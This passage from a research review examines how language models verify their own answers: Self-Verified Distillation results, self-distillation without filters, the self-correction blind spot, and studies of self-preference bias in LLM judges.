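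The true precision may be higher than these results suggest. Proving an answer wrong is easier than confirming it is right, so wrong answers are overrepresented in the reviewed sample. Some reviewers also applied a strict standard. One rejected an answer by o3-pro that named a novel matching the asker's description, because the answer gave false details about the book's length and publication. The asker later accepted the same novel when a person suggested it.

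In a separate comparison on 25 questions, the reviewers and the validator agreed on 92 to 100 per cent of the answers, depending on which of four models wrote them. For three of the models, agreement was 100 per cent only because both rejected every answer. Of the 25 answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the validator approved three and the reviewers approved one.

The models in UQ date from 2025 or earlier. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a newer system, Aletheia, which generates solutions and checks them in ordinary language. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a public database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It passed 212 solutions as potentially correct. Mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of these, and found 137 (68.5 per cent) fundamentally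 flawed and 63 (31.5 per cent) technically correct.

Only 13 of those 63 solved the problem Erdős intended. The other 50 gave valid arguments about a misread or badly worded statement, which often made the problem trivial. A check that compares the answer with the question as written cannot catch these errors. Eight of the 13 already had solutions in the literature. Nobody graded the solutions Aletheia rejected, so its recall is unknown.

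### Where checking is easier than answering

The benefit of a check varies greatly with the type of question. In 2024, Song and colleagues measured the generation-verification gap of Qwen-2 models on trivia questions and 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, using the better of two filtering thresholds for trivia.

| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
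|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Checking barely helped with trivia for models of any size. On sudoku, it raised the largest model's accuracy from 8.8 to 25.8 per cent but did not help the smaller models. Checking a completed grid is simple in principle, but a model still has to apply the rules without mistakes. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models lacked the reasoning ability to do this and had probably seen few examples of sudoku checking in training.

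On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models also gained nothing from most types of check. With some types, the relative gap grew steadily with the compute used to pretrain the model. When one model judged another's answers, a stronger judge increased the gap, while a stronger generator reduced it because its remaining errors were harder to spot.

More recent work complicates the result for trivia. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could supply the fact. When training continued on unrelated material, they lost the ability to supply it much faster than the ability to recognise it. The gap therefore exists only for facts that appear often enough in the training data for a model to recognise them, but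 not often enough for it to supply them.

The researchers found the same pattern in commercial models. GPT 5.4 was right 50 per cent of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When the researchers proposed a score instead, it accepted 80 per cent of the correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of the wrong ones. A judge with those rates would raise precision from 50 to 87 per cent, according to the filter formula. However, the wrong scores came from the researchers rather than from the model. A model may accept its own wrong answers more often, because it has already assigned them a high probability.

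Two further experiments support that concern. After the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models stated only the new version but accepted both as true. Commercial models were also worse at rejecting a song that had held a given chart position one week before or after the date in question than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. With more reasoning, GPT 5.4 accepted more correct statements but also more incorrect ones, so it was not a better judge overall.

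Lu and colleagues found consistently larger gains in mathematics and logic than in other subjects, but mainly when one model checked another. Newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, probably because they already do so while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of the outputs of Qwen3 models and 73 per cent of those of DeepSeek models, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This may explain why the results appear to conflict with those of Song and colleagues, who tested older models without such reasoning training.

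Even within mathematics, how easily an answer can be checked depends on its form. If a problem asks for a particular object, such as a graph with certain properties, a program can often test a proposed one quickly. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the vast majority of open problems ask for a proof of a general statement. They therefore require models to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. When they gave five models up to $300 per problem to work on 68 open Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent and the others solved none.

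An accepted Lean proof is correct for the exact statement it proves, so false acceptances almost disappear. The remaining risk is that the statement does not express the intended problem, so Bloom reviewed the machine-written statements. Requiring a Lean proof can lower recall, because a model may find a valid argument but fail to translate it into Lean, especially if the argument relies on published results that nobody has formalised.

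## Training on answers the model approved in Self-Verified Distillation

In May 2026, Lee and Liang used the three UQ checks, without the human reviewers, to select training data. In their method, Self-Verified Distillation, a model answers questions, checks its own answers, and trains on those that pass. Distillation usually means training one model to imitate another, often a stronger one, but here the model learns from its own answers, with no stronger model, software tools or ground truth to correct them.

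### From unlabelled questions to a training set

The questions come from OpenThoughts, a collection of questions with model-written answers. Lee and Liang took 53,125 questions in mathematics, 26,041 in science and 9,168 in programming, and discarded the answers. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes n answers to each question. The researchers remove malformed ones, such as those without a final answer.
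2. The model checks each remaining answer for relevance, for factual and logical errors, and for overall correctness. It repeats each check v times.
3. An answer passes only if every verdict on every check is positive.
4. If several answers to a question pass, only the first goes into the training set.
5. The researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting set.

In the main experiments, the model writes eight answers to each question (n = 8) and checks each answer five times (v = 5). The relevance check takes two calls to the model, one to infer a question from the answer and one to compare it with the original. The other two checks take one call each, so checking an answer once takes four calls. Each question therefore takes up to 8 × 5 × 4 = 160 calls for checking and 8 for writing the answers, or 168 in total. The total can be lower because a program can stop checking an answer after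 the first negative verdict. The maximum for all the mathematics questions is about 8.9 million calls.

Each accepted answer needs 15 positive verdicts. If the judge approved correct answers 95 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, only 46 per cent of correct answers would pass. Writing several answers to each question compensates for this strictness. If each answer has a 10 per cent chance of passing, eight independent answers give a 57 per cent chance of producing at least one training example.

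Sampling eight answers to each question also gives the model eight chances to approve a wrong one. If all eight answers to a question are wrong and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one enters the training set is 34 per cent.

### Results for three model sizes

Lee and Liang applied the method to Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. No teacher model took part in this training, but according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3's developers had already trained these small models to imitate larger Qwen3 models.

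The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training. AIME26 and HMMT are mathematics contests, GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and HLE is Humanity's Last Exam. LCBv5 and LCBv6 are sets of programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench.

| Test | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME26 | 9.7 → 12.7 | 59.3 → 69.3 | 62.0 → 64.7 |
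| HMMT | 6.7 → 10.0 | 39.3 → 46.0 | 42.3 → 48.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 16.7 → 26.4 | 50.8 → 60.4 | 61.1 → 63.1 |
| HLE | 12.3 → 11.4 | 8.5 → 10.0 | 8.7 → 12.0 |
| LCBv5 | 9.0 → 11.3 | 45.1 → 49.0 | 38.6 → 42.8 |
| LCBv6 | 10.1 → 11.9 | 37.5 → 41.9 | 32.4 → 38.2 |

Scores rose in 17 of the 18 comparisons. In the abstract, Lee and Liang report that the 4-billion-parameter model gained 16.7 points in mathematics, 11.1 in science and 8.3 in programming. Each figure is the sum of the gains on two tests, so the average gain per test is half as large, at 8.4, 5.6 and 4.2 points.

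AIME has 30 questions a year, so the 10-point gain on AIME26 means three more correct answers. Lee and Liang averaged the score over ten attempts, which reduces the effect of chance in how the model answers, but not in the training run or the choice of questions.

The procedure also uses ground truth in one place. During training, the researchers saved several versions of each model and chose one by its scores on other tests with known answers. A developer in a field without such tests would have no scores to guide that choice.

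### Doubts about the starting scores

Some of the gains may reflect low starting scores. Random guessing on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, would score 25 per cent. The smallest model started at 16.7 per cent, which suggests that it often failed to give a readable choice or ran out of space before reaching one. Training raised its score to 26.4 per cent, about the same as guessing. The model may simply have learned to finish its answers in the expected format.

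On HLE, the smallest model started at 12.3 per cent, well above the 4-billion and 8-billion models, neither of which exceeded that score even after training. Since the smallest model is much weaker on every other test, differences of a few points on HLE are poor evidence of ability. The programming scores are odd too. The 8-billion model started below the 4-billion one, and on LCBv5 it was still below the 4-billion model's starting score after training. The developers found the opposite order on a similar set of LiveCodeBench problems, with 57.5 per cent for the 8-billion model and 54.2 per cent for the 4-billion one.

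The developers' own scores for the untrained models allow a further check.

| Model and test | Before training (Lee and Liang) | After training (Lee and Liang) | Before training (Qwen3 developers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, GPQA Diamond | 16.7 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| 4 billion, GPQA Diamond | 50.8 | 60.4 | 55.9 |
| 8 billion, GPQA Diamond | 61.1 | 63.1 | 62.0 |
| 4 billion, MATH500 | 88.4 | 90.6 | 97.0 |
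| 4 billion, AIME24 | 65.7 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| 4 billion, AIME25 | 58.7 | 65.7 | 65.6 |

In every row, the untrained model scores higher in the developers' tests than in Lee and Liang's. In four of the six rows, the developers' score for the untrained model is about equal to or higher than Lee and Liang's score for the trained one. The clearest exception is the 4-billion-parameter model's result on GPQA Diamond.

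Test settings could explain much of the difference. The developers let the models write up to 38,912 tokens (words or pieces of words) per AIME answer, while Lee and Liang give a limit of 32,768 for generating and checking answers. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, also matters. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average on four mathematics contests from 34.0 to 38.1 per cent without further training. This 4.1-point increase is larger than the average mathematics gain of Lee and Liang's smallest model.

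### What extra answers and votes add

To find out which parts of the procedure matter, Lee and Liang trained the 4-billion-parameter model on sets built with 1, 4 or 8 answers per question and 1, 3 or 5 votes per check. They also trained it on unfiltered answers. The table shows their results, averaged over the three values of n and the two tests in each subject, in percentage points above the untrained model.

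| Votes per check | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2.4 | 3.3 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

Filtering made the clearest difference in programming. Training on unfiltered programs lowered the score on both tests, while eight of the nine filtered sets raised the average score. Training on unfiltered answers helped in mathematics and science, and in science five of the nine filtered sets gave smaller gains than the unfiltered set.

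A fair measure of the filter's contribution is therefore the gain over unfiltered training. With eight answers and five votes, that gain is 6.0 points in mathematics, 2.3 in science and 5.8 in programming.

The number of answers per question mattered most in mathematics when the filter was strict. With five votes per check, the average gain rose from 1.5 points with one answer to 3.7 with four and 8.4 with eight. With one vote per check, the gain stayed between 3.2 and 3.6 points. Programming showed no such pattern. There, one answer with three votes per check gained 4.1 points, and eight answers with five votes gained 4.2. The smaller setup took at most 13 calls per question instead of 168.

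Choosing the best setting in advance would also be difficult. In science, the setting with four answers and one vote did best on the validation tests but gained only 2.3 points on the final tests, less than unfiltered training did.

Lee and Liang then replaced the three checks with a single prompt that asks whether the answer is accurate and correct. In mathematics, with eight answers and five votes, the simple prompt gave an average gain of 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the full procedure. They conclude that the structure of the check matters. But the full procedure may do better because it is stricter, since it requires fifteen positive verdicts and the simple prompt requires five. Asking the simple question fifteen times would help distinguish these explanations.

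Training on every accepted answer, rather than only the first for each question, also reduced the gain in mathematics from 8.4 to 4.9 points. Lee and Liang suggest that the extra answers are redundant, include weaker reasoning, or give too much weight to questions with many accepted answers. Those are probably the easier questions.

All three mathematics comparisons rely on the same trained model, which scored 69.3 per cent on AIME26. Models trained on the other eight filtered sets in the first comparison scored at most 64.0, and reducing the votes from five to three lowered the score to 61.0. On HMMT, the same reduction lowered the score by only 0.3 points. If the shared model scored high on AIME26 by chance, the advantages of more answers, more votes, the three-part check and the first-answer rule are all smaller than they appear. Repeating the training with different random seeds would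 show how much these scores vary.

### Checking during training or at test time

A developer could also leave the model unchanged and use the checks when it answers questions. Lee and Liang tested this on the two mathematics contests. The unchanged model wrote up to eight answers to each question, checked them with five votes per check, and returned an accepted one.

| Model | Test | Untrained | Checks at test time | Trained on checked answers |
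|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | AIME26 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| 0.6 billion | HMMT | 6.7 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| 4 billion | AIME26 | 59.3 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| 4 billion | HMMT | 39.3 | 45.3 | 46.0 |
| 8 billion | AIME26 | 62.0 | 67.7 | 64.7 |
| 8 billion | HMMT | 42.3 | 47.0 | 48.7 |

The trained model did better in five of the six comparisons, but by 2 points or less, which is less than one question on a 30-question contest. The stronger reason to train is that the trained model needs one call per question instead of up to 168. Building the mathematics training set takes up to 8.9 million calls, and each later question saves up to 167. The calls saved would match the calls used after about 53,000 questions, which is very few for a widely used model. This estimate doesn't count the computation for fine-tuning.

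Checks at test time have the advantage of applying to the user's actual question. A developer could also do both by training the model and then checking its answers to important questions.

*What to Practice and What to Trust* (2026) reports a similar result in image generation, using an external checker instead of self-verification. A model trained on images that passed the check scored 91.4 when it generated a single image. The model that supplied the training images scored 91.1 when the checker chose the better of two images and 93.6 when it chose the best of four. Training therefore helped about as much as choosing between two images at test time.

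Lee and Liang do not report, even in the appendices, how many answers the model accepted or how many of those were correct, though they could have measured both on MATH500, whose answers are known and which they already used to choose between versions. The test-time results give a rough idea of the judge's precision. After checking, the 4-billion-parameter model was wrong on 32 per cent of the AIME26 questions and the smallest model on 89 per cent. These figures do not measure false acceptance exactly, since the model may have rejected all eight answers to some questions, and precision on the training questions also depends on how hard they are. Still, the figures make it likely that wrong answers entered the training sets, especially the smallest model's.

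### Why a filter that makes mistakes can help

As the filter formula shows, a judge that makes mistakes can still raise the share of correct answers, but the wrong answers that remain may reduce what the model gains from training.

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the harm such errors do in programming. They took a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that solved 20.4 per cent of the test problems and trained it on 1,300 programs it had written, together with a fixed set of reference solutions. Unit tests showed which programs were correct, so the researchers could replace correct programs with faulty ones and control exactly what share of the programs were correct.

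| Correct programs in the training set | Gain on new problems (points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 |
| 75% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 1.9 |

The gain was roughly proportional to precision, but even a set in which three quarters of the programs were faulty improved the model. Possible reasons are that a faulty program still contains many correct lines, and that faults differ from program to program, so the model does not learn the same mistake from all of them.

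When Zhou and colleagues discarded three quarters of the correct programs for each problem but kept the training set the same size, the result changed by only 0.03 points. Replacing a quarter of the set with faulty programs lowered it by 1.6 points. These results support Lee and Liang's strict rule of unanimity, as long as the model writes enough answers to fill the training set. Generating 32 programs per problem instead of 8 added 1.6 points with a strict filter but made no clear difference with a lenient one.

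Gureja and colleagues often got better results from a less strict filter, but their strict filter had removed many hard problems. Zhou and colleagues kept the mix of problems fixed. A strict filter can therefore still make results worse if it rejects every answer to the hardest questions.

These results apply to supervised fine-tuning, where rejecting a correct answer by mistake only leaves out a good example. In reinforcement learning, the same mistake penalises the model for a correct answer. When Zhou and colleagues gave a quarter of the correct programs a failing reward, the model wrote correct programs less often during training than it did with accurate rewards.

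Self-verification may also be worse than these figures suggest, even at the same precision. Zhou and colleagues took their faulty programs from the model's ordinary failures, whereas a model checking its own answers may approve the same misconception on many questions.

### Training without a filter

Lee and Liang's finding that unfiltered training harms programming conflicts with an earlier result from Apple. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They removed only empty answers and single-line stubs, then trained each model on the rest of its own output. All six models improved on LCBv6, by 2.1 to 12.9 points. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved most, from 42.4 to 55.3 per cent.

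Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one continuation is right, such as the value that must follow "if n ==". At a "fork", several are reasonable, such as starting a function with a loop or with a recursive call. No single temperature suits both, because a low temperature avoids mistakes at locks but leaves little variety at forks, while a high temperature does the reverse.

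Training can affect locks and forks differently because of how the researchers generate the solutions. They usually raise the temperature but allow only the most likely tokens at each position, which is called truncation. At a lock, truncation removes nearly every token except the correct one. At a fork, several good tokens remain, and the higher temperature makes their probabilities more equal. The model then learns these altered probabilities.

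In a small simulation, this raised the probability of the correct token at each lock from 75 to 94.8 per cent, and the chance of passing three locks in a row from 42 to 85 per cent. That makes it possible to use a higher temperature and explore more at the forks. Changing only the temperature of the original 30-billion-parameter model never raised its score above 43.5 per cent.

If this explanation is right, the solutions need not be correct. To test it, Zhang and colleagues generated training data at a very high temperature without truncation. About 62 per cent of the outputs contained no usable code, and many turned into multilingual gibberish. Training on them still raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score to 48.1 per cent, provided they applied truncation when testing it.

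Lee and Liang's unfiltered run does not refute this result, because the two studies used different models and training methods. The table compares that run with the closest run by Zhang and colleagues.

| | Lee and Liang, no filter | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a later version |
| Temperature for generating solutions | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Training steps | 4,000 | 300 |
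| Examples per step | 64 | 32 |
| Peak learning rate (size of the updates) | 0.00002 | 0.000005 |
| Change on LCBv6 | −1.1 points | +3.3 points |

Lee and Liang trained for much longer than Zhang and colleagues, and with larger updates. If their unfiltered set had one answer for each of the 9,168 programming questions, the full run would have used each answer about 28 times, compared with about once in Zhang and colleagues' run. That much repetition may make faulty programs more harmful. The lower temperature may matter too, although one of the six models in the Apple study improved with solutions generated at 0.8. Adding Lee and Liang's filter to Zhang and colleagues' method, with everything else unchanged, could show whether self-verification improves the model beyond the gain from altered probabilities.

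Self-distillation can also improve one ability at the expense of others. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-tested two methods in which a model learns to imitate how it behaves when given extra information, such as a correct solution. One had produced large gains in programming, but the original test reused the training problems. On new problems, the method lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 2.5 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it by 3.7. When the researchers trained the model on chemistry, its scores in biology, materials science, physics and tool use fell by an average of 16.6 points.

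Lee and Liang test on separate questions, but they report each model's results only in the subject it trained on, so their results would not show a similar loss in other subjects. Zhang and colleagues tested other subjects too. Their 30-billion-parameter models' scores changed little, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on AIME24 fell from 4.7 to 0.3 per cent because it often answered with a block of code instead of a number.

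## Why models pass their own errors

Self-confirmation and self-preference can both lead a judge to approve its own wrong answer, and a single approval doesn't show which was the cause. In the coat example, a judge that approves $80 no matter who wrote it can't detect the error, while one that approves $80 only when it wrote the answer itself is lenient. Researchers separate the two causes by keeping the error fixed and changing only who wrote it or who appears to have written it.

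### Self-correction before reasoning models

By 2023, several papers had reported that models reason better after reviewing their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced some of those gains to outside information. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again, for up to two rounds. In the earlier papers, researchers had used an answer key to stop the process once the answer was right, so the model could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the key. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

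| Model and test | First answer | After review, with answer key | After two reviews, without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. Leniency can't explain the falls in the last column, because a model that merely favoured its own work would have kept its answers, and its score would have stayed the same. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct.

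The wording of the prompt also affected the result. Llama-2's GSM8K score fell from 62.0 to 43.5 per cent after one review when it was prompted to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0 per cent when it was prompted to verify the answer and explain.

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors separately from correcting them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to puzzles such as sorting words alphabetically. They marked the first faulty step, if any, in each solution, mostly using human annotators, who almost always agreed. Five models then had to identify that step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, answering correctly 52.9 per cent of the time. It had not written the solutions, so self-preference could not have caused its mistakes.

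To test correction alone, the researchers cut each faulty solution off just before the marked step and had PaLM 2 write a different step and finish the solution. This corrected 18 to 44 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the type of puzzle, and made at most 11 per cent of the right ones wrong. Cutting at a random step corrected only 5 to 22 per cent. PaLM 2 could therefore fix many errors it could not reliably find, since it had located the faulty step in at most a quarter of the solutions.

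A filter only has to tell better answers from worse ones, which it could do without locating the errors. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had each of 14 models choose the best of several answers it had written, and compared that choice with an answer picked at random. The tests covered mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. In all but two of more than 50 comparisons, the model's choice was not significantly better than the random pick. GPT-4-turbo scored 93.6 per cent on GSM8K with random picks and 94.3 with its own choices. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model did worse with its own choices, scoring 36.6 per cent against 42.5 with random picks.

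These models could reject obviously wrong answers more easily than their own wrong answers. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the models' own wrong answers with cruder ones, such as numbers 100 times too large or too small, the models chose correctly more often.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, often recover from errors that researchers add to it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning and let the model continue. They tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and three versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

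The DeepSeek models seldom corrected the mistake openly. In 55 to 78 per cent of the GSM8K problems, however, their written reasoning ended in a wrong result but their final answer was right. In one case, the reasoning ended with $20, but the model gave the correct answer, $18. The Qwen3 model corrected its reasoning openly in 43 per cent of the problems, and in another 20 per cent it reached the right answer without openly correcting the mistake.

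When the researchers hid the question, the models had to rely on the faulty reasoning, but the silent recoveries still occurred. This is evidence against the possible explanation that the models ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again while writing the answer.

The models rarely recovered from their own errors. On unaltered GSM8K problems, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached a wrong result in its reasoning 17.5 per cent of the time. It still gave the right answer in 1.9 per cent of all cases, a recovery rate of about 11 per cent. For the other three models, the rate was between 5 and 9 per cent.

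Models catch planted errors more easily than their own because a planted error usually lands in a problem the model can solve, since these models solve most GSM8K problems, while natural errors are concentrated in the problems it can't. Whatever checking the model did while reasoning has also already removed the natural errors that are easiest to catch.

### The self-correction blind spot

A chat model receives a conversation with markers that show whether the user or the model wrote each turn. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) uses these markers to attribute the same error to either the user or the model. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and says the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model continues from a wrong answer placed at the start of its own turn, as if it had written that answer. In the paper's example, the model corrects the error when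 it appears in the user's message but not when it appears in its own turn.

Tsui measures the difference with a ratio:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases where the model reaches the right answer despite the error. The blind spot is 0 if the model corrects its own errors as often as the user's, and 1, or 100 per cent, if it corrects only the user's. On GSM8K problems with planted errors, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65.2 per cent of the errors in the user's message but only 1.9 per cent of those in its own turn, a blind spot of 97 per cent.

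The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 models without reasoning training. Lack of knowledge can't explain this, because the models corrected the same errors when a user appeared to have made them. Commercial models also had the blind spot, which averaged 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. In reasoning models it was small or negative, where a negative value means that the model corrected errors in its own turn more often than in the user's.

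When Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn, the blind spot shrank by 89.3 per cent on average. The table gives the average accuracy on the three sets of errors.

| Errors | In the model's turn | In the model's turn, followed by "Wait" | In the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| GSM8K problems with planted errors | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
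| Harder mathematics, with errors from real model solutions | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Most supervised fine-tuning examples are polished answers, and the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction. The typical example contains 30 such words in one collection of text written by reasoning models and 170 in another.

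To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those collections. The model's blind spot, measured on mathematics and trivial questions, fell by 76.0 per cent, although more than 98 per cent of the examples came from non-mathematical material. The model therefore seems to have learned a habit of correcting itself rather than more mathematics.

The ratio somewhat overstates the improvement, because the blind spot also shrinks when accuracy falls on errors in the user's message. On the planted GSM8K errors, accuracy rose from 1.9 to 36.3 per cent when the error was in the model's turn, but fell from 65.2 to 55.6 per cent when it was in the user's message.

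Tsui also found a consistent difference in the model's internal activity between the two versions. Shifting that activity towards the pattern for a user's error raised Llama's accuracy on errors in its own turn from 1.9 to 25.8 per cent, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activity in this direction, so "Wait" probably works in another way.

### Natural errors shown as someone else's

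The 64.5 per cent average comes from errors that the tested model did not make. Tsui also collected errors on mathematics and factual questions that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected. Tsui then gave each model its own errors in a user message, and the models reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of cases.

Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model has the knowledge to catch, because a failure could still have either cause. Some successes may also be lucky second attempts. Models still left about nine in ten natural errors uncorrected when the apparent author was changed, so the blind spot found with planted errors is weak evidence of how often a model wrongly approves its own answers.

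The blind spot also matters less for filtering training data than for self-correction within a conversation. In the filter used by Lee and Liang, each check is a separate request that gives the model the answer as text to assess. This resembles the version with the error in the user's message, so the filter should already avoid most of the blind spot. The remaining false acceptances probably involve errors that the model misses whether they are in its own output or in the user's message.

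### Comparing votes for wrong answers

A judge could still favor its own answers in a separate request if it responds to something familiar in the text. Early experiments gave a judge two answers, one of them its own, and counted how often it chose its own. A strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better, so later experiments counted only the cases in which its own answer was worse.

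Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out a remaining flaw. A judge's answer is most often wrong on questions it finds hard, and on those it may not be able to tell which answer is better. If it guesses, it will vote for its own wrong answer half the time, even if it doesn't favour its own answers.

The researchers' control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Suppose a judge answered the coat question with $80, and it gives that answer a 50 per cent chance of being better than the correct answer, $75. The researchers then show it $75 next to another model's wrong answer, say $85, and it gives the $85 a 45 per cent chance. Only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference, because the judge gives a wrong answer the other 45 points even when another model wrote it.

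The researchers applied this control to 16 models and the data from four earlier studies. The table gives a few of the results. The middle column is the first column minus the last.

| Judge and test | Vote for its own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Self-preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, programming | 15.3% | 14.8% | 0.5 |
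| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |

Roytburg and colleagues report that the judges' uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6 per cent of measured self-preference. Their abstract applies this figure to the results that stay statistically significant, but the results table supports the version in the body of the paper. The figure is the average reduction in measured self-preference across 50 of the table's 54 results. Including the other four, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged news summaries, would raise it to 93.5 per cent.

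The results vary widely around the average. In 28 of the 54, significant self-preference remained, with a mean of about 10 points. Results below zero, where the judge preferred the other model's wrong answer, count as reductions of more than 100 per cent, so in the average they offset results in which a clear preference survived. Large models were more likely to keep a preference, although some of these results rest on few questions (only 20 for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics).

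Even the remaining preference may not be leniency. In the coat example, the judge might prefer $80 to $85, whoever wrote the answer, because it treats equal percentages as cancelling. Roytburg and colleagues therefore ran a stricter comparison on mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions. They used only other models' answers that reached the same wrong result as the judge's. For eight of the 11 judges, the average preference was zero or negative. For Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, it was between 8 and 13 points. Agreement with the wrong result can't explain those preferences, because both answers reached it, but the judges may have rated their own reasoning as more convincing.

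The word "uncertainty" can also mislead. A judge may vote for another model's wrong answer because it is guessing or because it confidently makes the same mistake, and the control counts both as uncertainty. Both can let errors through a filter. A judge with no self-preference can still pass half of all wrong answers, whether they are its own or another model's.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether models favour their own answers over others that are about equally good. They used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score answers out of 10 and paired those whose average scores differed by at most 0.25. They then measured how often a judge chose its own answer, and subtracted a baseline from comparisons that did not involve its answers. Among the 20 models, stronger ones often showed more self-preference. Having the judge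 compare the answers on one criterion at a time, instead of giving an overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5 per cent on average. The two scoring models agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.66, so some of the paired answers may have differed in quality.

### Labelling an answer as the judge's own

The judges in Roytburg and colleagues' experiments were not told who had written the answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a prompt names the author. To remove the influence of writing style, the study had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

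Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than those of other models. Much of this difference was deserved. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

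The researchers then labeled each selection as either the judge's own or another language model's. Half of the labels were false. The "self" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, and the true author made no significant difference.

| True author | Average score with "self" label | Average score with "other" label |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

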